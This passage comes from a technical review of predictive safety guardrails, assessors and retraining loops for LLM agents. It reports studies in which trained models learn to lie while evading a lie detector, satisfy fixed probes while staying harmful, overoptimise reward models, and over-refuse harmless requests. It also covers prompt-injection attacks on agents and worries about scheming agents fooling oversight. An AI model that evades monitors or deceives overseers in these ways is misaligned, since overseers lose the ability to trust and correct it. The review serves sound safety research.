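SafePred's results reflect the combined effect of the forecast, the guidance and the gate, so they don't show which of these made the agent safer. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, published in November 2026, tried to separate these effects. It compared agents with no prediction, agents that could ask a predictor for advice, and agents whose actions had to pass a check. In the main comparison, the same language model served as both agent and predictor.

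The digital tasks came from a benchmark of 210 tasks in eight domains, introduced in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026). The user's request is always harmless, and the risk comes from the agent's mistakes, such as passing information to the wrong person. The other environment, IS-Bench, simulates household tasks.

The scores for digital tasks in the table run from 0 to 100. Safety adherence falls when the agent breaks limits on tools, data or the flow of information. Task completion includes partial credit. For household tasks, safe success is the share of runs in which the agent completed the task and passed the safety checks.

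| Agent | Setting | Digital: safety adherence | Digital: task completion | Household: safe success | Household: task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | No prediction | 76.8 | 83.6 | 23.0% | 77.6% |
| | Advice | 73.4 | 84.4 | 24.2% | 77.6% |
| | Enforced check | 85.1 | 82.4 | 22.4% | 77.6% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | No prediction | 69.5 | 88.1 | 20.4% | 96.2% |
| | Advice | 70.1 | 88.2 | 20.0% | 96.8% |
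| | Enforced check | 72.2 | 88.2 | 33.0% | 92.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | No prediction | 64.4 | 85.7 | 28.3% | 98.7% |
| | Advice | 62.5 | 84.2 | 28.9% | 96.6% |
| | Enforced check | 74.5 | 77.3 | 21.2% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | No prediction | 72.5 | 89.8 | 27.5% | 97.5% |
| | Advice | 75.1 | 83.3 | 22.0% | 95.0% |
| | Enforced check | 78.3 | 85.2 | 26.0% | 94.0% |

On digital tasks, the enforced check improved adherence for all four agents, by 2.7 to 10.1 points. GLM-5.3-Flash had the largest gain but also the largest drop in task completion, 8.4 points. On household tasks, the check raised safe success for Gemini-3.7-Flash and lowered it for the other three, two of them only slightly.

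Some of these differences are probably noise. Without predictions, Qwen3.5-27B had adherence scores of 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8 in three separate comparisons. GPT-5.6-Terra never requested advice on household tasks, yet its safe success was 5.5 points lower when advice was available. Predictions can't have caused this drop, because the agent received none.

The evidence that advice harmed Qwen3.5-27B is stronger. Its adherence fell by 3.4 points when it received its own forecasts, by 4.8 with forecasts from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and by 5.9 with forecasts from Gemini-3.7-Flash. The enforced check improved adherence with all three predictors, by 8.3 points with Qwen's own forecasts but by only 3.7 with DeepSeek's and 2.7 with Gemini's.

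The check increased token use per task from about 135,000 to 850,000 in the digital environment (6.31 times the baseline) and from 45,000 to 141,000 in the household one (3.15 times). Each blocked action requires another proposal and another prediction, and the models have to process the task history again each time.

Agents made poor use of the predictor's advice. They consulted it in 25% to 47% of digital runs and usually changed their next action afterwards, but unsafe actions became safe at a recorded rate of at most 20%. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, found a similar problem in ordinary tasks. They let nine models that process images and text simulate an action before taking it. In tasks that involved acting in an environment, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its forecasts were accurate.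 Some models used the simulator in fewer than 1% of cases, and most did slightly worse on average when they had access to it.

Advice can work better when the agent doesn't have to ask for it. In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) tested a household agent based on GPT-4o-mini. Their monitor added a warning to the agent's instructions whenever the predicted probability of staying safe fell below 0.9. The warning gave the rule at stake, the current situation and the evidence for the prediction. Unsafe outcomes fell from 40.6% to 14.1% of runs, while task completion fell from 59.4% to 47.7%. Stopping the agent at the same threshold cut unsafe outcomes to 2.6%, but it also cut task completion to 10.4%. The November study used stronger agents and different tasks, so how the agent received advice may not be the only reason the results differ.

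### Looking several actions ahead

The November study also tested the predictions separately, on recordings of past runs. Seven models predicted whether a particular action would be risky, from the proposed action up to the sixth action in digital runs and the third in household runs.

In the researchers' example, an agent inspects an internal report, drafts a summary and then publishes a version that contains identifiers. Only the third action breaks a rule. A predictor that runs before the first action has to predict both that the agent will publish and that it will leave the identifiers in.

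Recall dropped sharply after the first action for several models. For Qwen3.5-27B on digital tasks, recall was lower at every later action than at the first, whichever rules it received and whether it predicted the target action directly or imagined the intervening steps first. The decline was not always steady. However, recall stayed fairly stable for Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, when it predicted directly.

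Accuracy often didn't show the drop because most actions were harmless. Predictors also identified the right rule less reliably when they predicted further ahead. Feedback that cites the wrong rule could lead the agent to fix the wrong thing.

Some of the decline is unavoidable, because a recorded run shows only one way the agent might have continued and a reasonable forecast can describe another. A system that checks every action can catch the identifiers just before publication, without predicting them three steps earlier. Long-range forecasts matter more when an early step is hard to undo, as in the Python example.

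### What happens when the feedback is wrong

The researchers altered the feedback under the enforced check to test whether agents used the content of the forecasts. In one version, they replaced the explanation with unrelated text, such as a remark that the workspace contains several folders. In another, they inverted the whole prediction, so that safe actions appeared risky and vice versa. They also replaced the forecast with the result of running the action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment. The table gives the digital results for Qwen3.5-27B.

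| Feedback | Basis for the gate's decision | Safety adherence | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | no gate | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal | original risk judgment | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant text | original risk judgment | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted prediction | reversed risk judgment | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Sandbox result | observed result of the action | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Safety still improved when the explanation was irrelevant, so the researchers conclude that better safety scores don't prove that an agent has made faithful use of a prediction. They are right, but the forecasts could still have helped, because the gate kept the original risk judgment and could block a report with identifiers in it. But the agent had no way to find out what was wrong, which probably explains why it completed less of its work.

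The inverted predictions show that an agent can get a high safety score by doing almost nothing, because the score falls only when the agent breaks a limit. Most proposed actions are harmless, so a gate that inverts the predictions blocks most of what the agent tries to do. With this gate, Gemini-3.7-Flash had a perfect adherence score of 100 but a task completion of only 4.7. A guardrail's safety score therefore means little unless its developers also report how much work the agent completed.

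Irrelevant text raised adherence for GLM-5.3-Flash but lowered it for Gemini-3.7-Flash, so the content of the explanation seems to have mattered for Gemini. Sandbox results raised Gemini's adherence from 72.2 to 82.4 and slightly improved its task completion. They did not make Qwen or GLM safer, even though they were more reliable than forecasts. A sandbox test covers only one action, so the agent can still break a rule later.

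A prediction can mislead an agent. In one run, an agent about to file a compliance report asked for a forecast, which predicted no violations. The agent took this as confirmation and filed the report, but the benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule.

In another run, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a power strip. The gate blocked the action, and the predictor recommended switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulated strip had no working switch. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor gave a risk of 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, although the strip was still on. The gate allowed the action, and the run failed both its safety check and its task.

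Repeated attempts make a gate less effective, just as they help an attacker get past a safety assessor. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a safeguard that limits retries. When the retries run out, the system blocks the action permanently and sends a person the full history, including all the feedback.

### The cost of interrupting an agent

Some of the benefit of an enforced check may come from the interruption rather than the prediction. A blocked agent takes fewer actions, so it has fewer chances to break a rule, and it may notice its own mistake when it has to reconsider. Blocking the same share of actions at random would help separate these effects from the value of the prediction, but the November study had no such control.

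In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) did include random interventions, but they measured task success, not safety. They trained a small language model as a critic on 7,636 steps from past agent runs, each labelled with whether the run eventually succeeded. On new tasks, the critic predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the last action and let the agent try again, or kept the action and added a warning.

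The interventions usually made the agents less successful. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of information, success rates fell from 57.0% to at best 54.7% for Qwen-3-8B and from 64.0% to at best 38.5% for MiniMax-M2.1. Most of the harm came from interrupting agents in their first two steps, when they were already on course to succeed. A single interruption could make an agent abandon a correct answer and search for another.

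Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails without help, r the share of those that intervention rescues, and d the share of otherwise successful tasks that it ruins. The change in the success rate is

p·r − (1 − p)·d

so intervention helps only if p is greater than d/(r + d). In a trial on simulated household tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time, r was about 0.12 and d about 0.56. The threshold was therefore 82%, and the formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. The full test confirmed a small gain. With the same r and d, an agent that failed only half its tasks would lose 22 points.

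The critic's interventions did only slightly better than random ones. Qwen-3-8B's success rate on HotPotQA was 57% without interruption, 51% with the critic (54% at the best threshold), and 49% when the researchers interrupted it at random as often as the critic would have. Even a perfect predictor that interrupted only runs that were going to fail would have raised success rates by just 4 to 8 percentage points across the three agents.

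A safety gate depends less on the agent's ability to recover, because blocking a harmful action prevents it whatever the agent does next. The formula still describes how much work is lost because of the gate. An operator might accept many abandoned reports to prevent one disclosure of personal data, but not to prevent a minor formatting mistake.

### What to tell the agent

Specific feedback can reduce lost work. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that encounter malicious instructions while working on a legitimate task. Their guardrail can let the agent proceed, make it refuse, or prompt it to revise its plan. Revising the plan suits the report example, because publishing a summary is legitimate and the agent only needs to remove the identifiers.

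Sun and colleagues compared this system, which gives specific feedback, with an earlier one from *ToolSafe* (2026), which gives the agent a general hint to try safer tools. When Qwen3-32B met malicious instructions in its tools' output, the two systems were about equally safe. The attack succeeded in 10% of cases with the general hint and 6% with the specific feedback. But the agent completed the user's original task in 16% of cases with the hint and 62% with the specific feedback. The two systems also use differently trained guard models, so the difference in feedback may not explain the whole gap.

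Even a correct warning may have no effect. Sun and colleagues found that existing guardrails detected an average of 59% of such attacks, but that the system stopped fewer than 38% of the detected ones. More detailed warnings don't always help. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced their standard warning with an explanation tailored to the situation, Qwen-3-8B's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, but MiniMax-M2.1's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

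Other designs tell the agent less. The guardrail in *StepGuard* (2026) blocks unsafe actions and prompts the agent to reflect, without giving a reason. Developers can also try to change an agent's behaviour by altering its internal activations, but a short written reminder worked better in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026), which compared the two using 111 runs in which agents had obeyed malicious instructions.

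Some rules don't require a forecast. *LeanGuard* (2026) describes a system that checks each proposed action against formal rules and the recorded state of the task, and mathematically proves that its guarantee holds. If the system denies an action, the agent can use its feedback to correct the proposal. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) argues that guardrails based on language models can't guarantee compliance, because their outputs are probabilistic. A formal rule can reliably stop an agent from sending a file to an outside address, but it is less suited to deciding whether an anonymous complaint contains enough detail to identify its author.

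### From prompted predictors to assessors

SafePred and the November study use general-purpose language models as predictors, which are given the rules and asked for a forecast. These models are not assessors, because they have not been trained on how the particular agent has behaved. Chen and colleagues did train a smaller version of SafePred on 1,417 examples, but it learned to imitate larger models' predictions rather than learning from real outcomes. The examples also came from OS-Harm, the benchmark they tested it on.

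A few systems learn from past runs. ProbGuard records how often an agent moves from one state to another. In one example, when the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off, it turned the stove on in 31 of 184 transitions, an estimated probability of 17%. ProbGuard combines such probabilities to estimate the chance that the agent will eventually leave the stove unattended for too long.

In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) built a similar model from 357 runs on 40 tasks. In communication tasks, an agent that had reached even a mildly risky state had an 85% chance of breaking a safety rule within five steps. In technical tasks, the chance stayed below 5% from any state. A predictor that ignored the type of task would therefore give too many warnings in technical tasks and too few in communication tasks.

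Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard, a small network, on labelled steps from the SafetyDrift benchmark. DreamGuard keeps a running summary of the task and gives one score for immediate danger and another for risk that builds up gradually. It then passes, holds or blocks the action. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds, which avoids the delay of asking a large model for a forecast.

On new SafetyDrift runs, DreamGuard caught 96.3% of unsafe runs and wrongly interrupted 3.7% of safe ones. These percentages match 26 of 27 unsafe runs and one of 27 safe ones, which are too few for precise estimates. On three other benchmarks, it caught 74% to 77% of unsafe runs and interrupted 10% to 29% of safe ones. DreamGuard can stop an action, but it doesn't suggest a safer one.

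Vasudev and colleagues' critic is the closest to an assessor, since it is a separate model trained on the results of past runs. But it predicts ordinary failure, and intervening based on its predictions was not useful despite its high AUROC. An assessor that predicts equally well could have the same problem.

The irrelevant-text test gives some idea of how a safety assessor might perform, because an agent blocked by an assessor would usually learn that its action was too risky but not why. In that test, Qwen3.5-27B kept its safety gain, but its task completion fell by about ten points. The risk judgment there came from a prompted language model, so an assessor's results could be better or worse. It might help to have a low-compute assessor check every action and a language model explain only the blocked ones.

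Feedback also changes the behaviour that an assessor has learned to predict. Its evaluation records would normally come from agents working without interruption, but once it gives feedback, it would also have to judge proposals that an agent had revised after a warning. Developers would therefore need records from runs with feedback switched on.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend running 50 to 100 tasks with and without an intervention before using it. Fifty may be too few, because an agent that succeeds on 11% of tasks gives only about five successes per run for estimating d. A trial of a safety assessor would need to count rule violations as well as completed tasks, and to include a third group of runs in which the system blocks actions at random, in the same proportion as the assessor does.

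## Using predicted failures to retrain the subject

A guardrail handles one action at a time and does not fix the agent's weaknesses. Developers could instead use predicted failures to retrain the underlying model so that it fails less often. Researchers have tested parts of such a training loop, but their safety experiments all use predictors that take the model's finished responses as input.

### The training loop

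For the medical chatbot, the assessor would rate a large batch of new questions and mark those the chatbot will probably answer badly. The chatbot answers the marked questions, and pharmacists or a stronger model with access to a drug database correct its answers. The developers train the chatbot on these corrections. They then run the new version on fresh questions, refit the assessor to the results and start again.

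The assessor only selects which outputs people review, and the chatbot learns from their labels. If the pharmacists make a systematic mistake, the chatbot learns it from their corrections and the assessor learns it from their scores, so both models will be wrong in the same way.

### Spending a labelling budget

Suppose users have asked 10,000 questions, and the chatbot would answer 500 of them dangerously: 400 about drug interactions and 100 about doses for children. The assessor's training data had no questions about children, so it rates all such questions as safe. Of the questions it rates as riskiest, 40% lead to dangerous answers. The pharmacists have time to check 400 answers.

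| Answers checked | Interaction failures found | Child-dose failures found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 at random | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| The 400 riskiest | 160 | 0 | 160 |
| The 300 riskiest and 100 others at random | 123 | 1 | 124 |

Developers find eight times as many failures to learn from when they check the questions the assessor marks instead of a random sample. But none of these are child-dose failures, and if new evaluation records come only from marked questions, later rounds will miss them too. The marked questions also can't be used to measure the overall failure rate, estimated at 5% from the random sample. Splitting the budget between marked and random questions keeps most of the gain, although there is still a 35% chance that 100 random checks will find no child-dose failures.

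*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) makes a similar comparison for a detector that flags lies in finished responses. In one case, 10% of 120,000 responses are lies. Experts label 3,000 random responses and find 300 lies, which are enough to train a detector that catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest responses. They then review the 15,000 responses it flags, which include 9,600 lies. Labeling the same total of 18,000 responses at random would find only 1,800. The advantage is smaller when lies are common. If half the responses were lies, a more precise detector would help experts find 51,000 of them with 54,600 labels, compared with 27,300 if they labeled at random.

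Some failures appear only when a model answers the same prompt many times. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) collects five responses to each prompt and uses them, along with features of the prompt, to predict which prompts would produce failures if sampled more times. A developer could then use the remaining samples on those prompts.

### Choosing data, giving rewards and choosing subjects

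Choosing which cases to label is the safest use of an assessor in training, because a wrong prediction only wastes a label. The same applies when a program can check the answers and the scarce resource is computing power. Many developers train models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from them. For a group of eight answers and a success probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

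1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

which is 99% when p is 0.5 but only 8% when p is 0.01 or 0.99. A predictor that estimates p in advance can direct the computing power to prompts of middling difficulty.

In *V₀*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) built such a predictor for mathematics questions. It uses 256 recent questions and the subject's results on them to represent the subject's current version, then estimates the chance of success on a new question. Using it to allocate attempts during training improved a 4-billion-parameter model's results on a mathematics benchmark by about 2% compared with allocating them without it. *TRACE* (2026) describes a similar predictor for agents, which also estimates the chance of success from partly completed tasks. Its predictions affect only how many attempts the agent makes, not the rewards.

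Using the assessor's predicted score as a reward or penalty is riskier, because training then changes the subject in whatever way raises that score. If the score is too high for some kind of answer, the subject can learn to give that kind more often.

Developers can also use assessors to choose between subjects. They might train several versions of a chatbot and release the one whose failures are easiest to predict. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest training models to be more predictable but don't try it. They point out that predictability alone is a bad target, since a model that always fails is perfectly predictable. Their benchmark therefore uses the predictably valid region.

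### Why an anticipative score cannot rank answers

Suppose the chatbot drafts two answers to a question about combining two medicines. One warns of bleeding and the other says there is no danger. The assessor estimated a 0.35 chance of an acceptable answer before either draft existed, so both drafts get the same score.

Training on that score would have no useful effect. GRPO compares each answer with the group's average, and here every difference is zero. Simpler reinforcement methods don't avoid the problem. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the subject gives answer y to prompt x, and let s(x) be a score that depends only on the prompt. The average training update is

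Σ P(y | x) · s(x) · ∇ log P(y | x) = s(x) · ∇ Σ P(y | x) = s(x) · ∇1 = 0

where the sums run over all possible answers and ∇ means the change with respect to the subject's weights. The answers' probabilities always add up to 1, so the updates cancel out on average.

A reactive judge, which reads the drafts, might score the first 0.9 and the second 0.1. With the anticipative score of 0.35 as a baseline, the first draft is 0.55 above expectation and the second 0.25 below, so training reinforces the first and discourages the second. A reactive model cannot replace an anticipative one either. When Zhang and colleagues gave a 72-billion-parameter reward model only the question, its AUROC for predicting the subject's success was between 0.54 and 0.69.

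There are two partial exceptions. A subject can use an anticipative score to decide whether to answer, for example if declining earns a fixed reward and answering earns a reward equal to the predicted chance of success. And if the assessor reads the subject's activations on the prompt, developers can adjust the subject's weights directly to improve the score. But that changes how the subject represents the question, and the subject may still give the same dangerous answer.

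### Retraining with a safety judge

Bhatt, Chinchure and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization*, tested retraining with a reactive judge. Their method, AWARE, addresses the common problem that training a model for a new task can make it less safe. They fine-tuned small Llama models on 5,000 examples, 10% of them deliberately harmful. For each prompt, the subject wrote four answers, and a separate model, Gemma 12B, scored their safety from 0 to 1. When the scores were low or varied widely, training relied more on the judge and less on imitating the example answer. When all four answers were clearly unsafe, the subject learned to refuse.

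The table gives results for the 1-billion-parameter model. A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, classified the responses to a set of harmful requests as harmful or not. The quality score measures how factual and faithful the model's answers to ordinary instructions were.

| Training | Harmful responses | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.5% | 74.2 |
| AWARE without refusal training | 65.2% | 75.1 |
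| AWARE, refusal if the average safety score is below 0.3 | 33.7% | 75.2 |
| AWARE, refusal if the average safety score is below 0.6 | 5.8% | 52.1 |

With the standard threshold of 0.3, the model became much safer without losing quality, but it still responded harmfully to a third of the requests. Raising the threshold to 0.6 nearly eliminated harmful responses but also made the model refuse many harmless requests. AWARE reduced the 3-billion-parameter model's harmful responses from 93.5% to 22.5%.

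The judge's accuracy mattered little. Gemma classified 79% of test responses correctly, and replacing it with a model that classified 64.5% correctly raised the share of harmful responses from 33.7% to 37.3%. Bhatt and colleagues attribute the small effect to averaging four scores. Another possible reason is that much of the improvement came from refusals, for which the judge mostly has to recognise a harmful request.

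The paper's formula for balancing the judge against the example answers can't be the one the researchers used. It sets the judge's weight to (1 − 3e^(−s))(1 − m²), limited to between 0 and 1, where m is the mean of the four safety scores and s is their standard deviation. Because the scores lie between 0 and 1, s can't exceed 0.5, so the first factor is always negative and the weight is always zero. But the paper's plots show weights that start high and fall during training. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to check the code.

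An assessor could complement such a judge by predicting which prompts would get four unsafe answers, which would save the work of generating and scoring them.

### When the assessor goes out of date

Like feedback during a task, retraining changes the behaviour that the assessor has learned to predict. Suppose the chatbot's interaction failures fall from 400 to 100 after the first round. The 400 questions that the old assessor rates as riskiest now lead to about 40 dangerous answers instead of 160, so three quarters of its previously correct warnings are now false alarms. The 100 child-dose failures remain and now make up half of all failures instead of a fifth. The old assessor therefore overestimates the risk of interaction failures and still fails to predict the child-dose failures.

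Zhang and colleagues measured this kind of drift during real training. They saved about 250 versions of each of three models and predicted which questions each version would answer correctly. Success rates from the previous pass through the training data gave an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.86, while the predictor reached 0.88 to 0.91 with up-to-date results. These figures overstate performance on new questions because earlier versions had often answered the same questions. On questions absent from all earlier records, the predictor's AUROC was about 0.7. A conventional predictor that the researchers retrained at every step reached only 0.51 to 0.56, so frequent retraining doesn't guarantee useful predictions for new questions.

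Predictors that rely on a model's internal representations may fail more abruptly. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect toxic comments from a language model's embeddings, then added noise to imitate a model update. AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50, but average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and the classifiers made 72% of their mistakes with high confidence. An operator who monitored confidence could easily have missed the failure.

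The simulated update was probably much larger than the paper suggests. The paper describes noise of 0.02 as a rotation of about 1 degree, but its formula adds random noise of that size to each of the embedding's roughly 900 numbers. The noise would then be about 60% as long as the embedding, and the rotation about 30 degrees. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may behave differently. Their advice to retrain safety classifiers after every model update, and to test them on newly labelled data, is still sensible.

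### When the subject learns to avoid detection

A predictor can also fail because training rewards the subject for fooling it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual pattern with a fixed reward model. The subject's score keeps rising, but the quality people would judge its answers to have improves for a while and then often declines.

Cundy and Gleave studied this effect in a setting that rewards lying. In one of their examples, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and an executive asks the app's AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened. The researchers simulated labellers who preferred a lie to the truth 73% of the time if the detector missed the lie, but only 5% of the time if the detector flagged it. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on these preferences.

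With GRPO, models trained with a detector that caught less than about 70% of lies lied in more than 85% of their responses, while those trained with one that caught over 90% were mostly honest. A stronger penalty for drifting from an honest starting model also reduced lying. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the model learns from a fixed set of answer pairs instead of generating its own answers during training, the lying rate stayed below 25% for realistic detectors.

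The detector read the original model's activations, so the trained model could evade it only by changing its wording. When asked whether independent auditors had verified a company's environmental claims, one trained model called them "part of their verified corporate strategies" and said that no independent check was needed. The answer was false, but the detector gave it a 0.06% chance of being a lie.

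A prompt-only assessor does not take the subject's answers as input, but it is trained on scores of those answers, so the subject's behavior can still distort its predictions. If retraining teaches the subject to produce failures that the judge scores as successes, refitting the assessor on those scores will make it worse, because it will predict success on the prompts where the judge is wrong.

### Refitting and held-out checks

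One way to address both dangers is to keep updating the predictor. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers fitted probes to a model's activations on harmful and harmless responses. They then trained the model to move its activations to the harmless side, with a penalty for changing its behaviour on ordinary requests. The subjects included a version of Llama 3 8B whose ability to refuse had been removed beforehand.

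With fixed probes, the models learned to satisfy the probes completely but stayed harmful, with harmfulness scores above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Harmfulness fell substantially when the researchers updated the probes after every training step. In a separate experiment, Qwen3-14B's honesty score on a test of lying under pressure rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with several. These scores are probably a little high, because the researchers used the same 100 test prompts to choose the best version of each model.

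The safer models didn't always give sensible answers. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, on the grounds that a "bomb" can mean a delicious dish. Many other responses were garbled, and explicit refusals made up at most 1%. A probe can push a model away from harmful answers without showing it what a good answer looks like. The expert corrections in the full loop would provide examples of good answers.

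New probes could still detect harmfulness after training, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 before. This suggests that the models had not hidden the concept. The main test used responses from existing datasets, though, so it shows that a trained model still distinguishes other writers' harmful text from harmless text, but not whether a probe would catch the model's own remaining failures.

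Updating a reward model between rounds of training also helps. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with a small language model as the subject and a much larger reward model standing in for human judges. In each round, they collected judgments of the subject's latest answers and retrained a small reward model. Overoptimisation decreased, mostly in the first three rounds, but some remained after the fourth. Restarting the subject from its original version each round was reliable, but continuing from the latest version often failed to undo early damage.

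Wolf and colleagues got by far the best results when they kept the data from all earlier rounds. This method needs adapting for assessors, because a record that the chatbot failed on a question applies only to the version that failed, whereas a judgment that an answer is dangerous stays true whoever wrote the answer. An assessor trained on old and new records therefore needs to be given the version that produced each one.

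Developers can also keep a second assessor or judge out of training and use it only for checks, as Cundy and Gleave recommend. In one of their runs, 93% of the trained model's responses were lies and almost all scored below the detector's threshold, but many still scored much higher than honest responses. A check with a lower threshold would have caught those higher-scoring lies but also raised more false alarms.

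AWARE offers weaker evidence on the same point. GPT-4o-mini measured harmfulness in every test, and in one version it was also the training judge. If the subject had learned to exploit that judge's mistakes, its measured harmfulness should have been much lower in that version. It was 33.5%, almost the same as the 33.7% with Gemma as the training judge. However, both judges are language models and may make the same mistakes. A held-out judge also loses its independence if developers repeatedly use its verdicts to decide which version to keep.

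### How much of the loop researchers have run

No published study seems to have trained an anticipative safety assessor on a subject's own failures, used it to help retrain the subject, and then refitted the assessor. The closest studies cover different parts of this process.

| Predictor | Predicts harm or lying? | Learned from the subject's own results? | Works before the output? | Updated as the subject changed? |
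|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge used by Bhatt and colleagues | yes | no | no | no |
| Lie detector of Cundy and Gleave | yes | no | no | no |
| Probes in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* | yes | no | no | yes |
| Predictor of Zhang and colleagues | no, mathematical errors | yes | yes | yes |

The updated probes come closest to a full safety loop, but the researchers refitted them on the same 1,500 labelled responses throughout the harmfulness experiments. The updates tracked changes in the model's activations but added no newly discovered failures. To test the loop directly, researchers could retrain two copies of a subject with the same number of expert labels, choosing the cases with a safety assessor for one copy and at random for the other. They would then compare the copies on new prompts, using a judge that was not used in the training.

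## Overseeing systems that exceed human judgement

The retraining loop relies on experts who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Some tasks have no such experts, and these tasks will become more common as AI systems improve. An assessor would be most valuable on them, because people would have few other ways to judge the answers, but the scores used to train it would also be least reliable there.

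### The case for a small model watching a large one

Predicting whether an answer will be acceptable can be easier than producing it. A clerk at a translation agency who reads no Japanese can still learn from past complaints that one translator often makes mistakes in contracts but rarely in letters. A more skilled translator doesn't make the clerk's job much harder, as long as clients keep reporting mistakes. Similarly, a small assessor might monitor a language model far more capable than itself.

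Some earlier results support this idea. The random forest in the data-wrangling study needed only about 1,400 comparisons per prediction, yet it ranked prompts nearly as well as GPT-3's own confidence. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, a random forest used GPT-4o's ratings of questions to predict when o1, a stronger model, would succeed, although its predictions were only modestly accurate on new benchmarks.

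However, these assessors learned from answer keys. If none of the agency's clients can read Japanese either, they will complain only about late deliveries and bad formatting, and the clerk will learn to predict those complaints instead of mistranslations. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that assessors could flag convincing but wrong answers, but this faces the same difficulty, because where people cannot judge the answers, developers may have records only of which ones people found convincing.

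### How a grading error becomes the assessor's standard

Suppose a coding agent writes 1,000 programs. Most are routine, but 200 handle encryption, where a small mistake can make a program insecure. Graders catch every flaw in the routine programs but only one in ten of those in the encryption programs.

| | Routine programs | Encryption programs |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 800 | 200 |
| Actually acceptable | 720 (90%) | 80 (40%) |
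| Graded as acceptable | 720 (90%) | 188 (94%) |
| Assessor's prediction | 0.90 | 0.94 |

An assessor that can distinguish only the two kinds of program, and learns the grades perfectly, will rate encryption programs as safer. If its developers test it on more grades from the same people, its calibration will be perfect and its AUROC will be 0.54, which is poor but not alarming. Its AUROC against the true outcomes is 0.25, much worse than guessing.

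The operator then asks a security expert to check the 100 programs the assessor rates riskiest. All of them are routine, and about 10 are faulty. A random sample of 100 programs would include about 20 faulty ones, and 100 encryption programs would include about 60. If the original graders did the checking instead, they would miss most of the encryption flaws again.

More data wouldn't help, because ten times as many grades would only confirm the figure of 0.94. The harm comes from mistakes concentrated in one kind of task, and random mistakes would do much less damage. If the graders reversed one verdict in ten at random, the assessor would predict 0.82 for routine programs and 0.42 for encryption, which is still the right order. Automated judges already make concentrated mistakes when they label responses as safe or unsafe. People can often expose these mistakes by checking a sample, but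 they can't do that for tasks beyond human judgement.

### Errors that checkers share

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) examines this problem in a plan to have AI agents do much of the research on making AI safe. Each generation of agents would help estimate the probability that the next is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). The paper argues that this estimate could be badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage it.

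The paper calls the difficult cases "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". These tasks have no clear criteria for success, and human judgement on them is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what an honesty test implies about a model's behaviour outside the test. If developers train agents on human approval of such work, the remaining errors will tend to be the ones that reviewers are least likely to notice. Later experiments often correct errors in human research, but researchers can't safely correct an overoptimistic estimate by releasing a dangerous model and waiting to see what happens.

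Combining many studies doesn't solve the problem if they share a mistake. Suppose ten studies all conclude that a model is safe, and each has an independent 20% chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is about one in 10 million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that they are all unsound is at least 10%. Similarly, ten assessors trained on the grades in the coding example would all approve the encryption programs, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

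The paper's argument is conceptual and doesn't estimate how common such errors are. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) provide some evidence in *TASTE* on how well people and models judge safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for safety experiments. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements a researcher made with strong confidence after discussion. The final benchmark has 92 pairs with a clear gap in scores, and other researchers agree with its labels an estimated 77% of the time.

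The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues could not clearly distinguish any other model from chance, and the lowest score was about 41%. Changing the order of the two proposals shifted some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although they were instructed not to focus on this.

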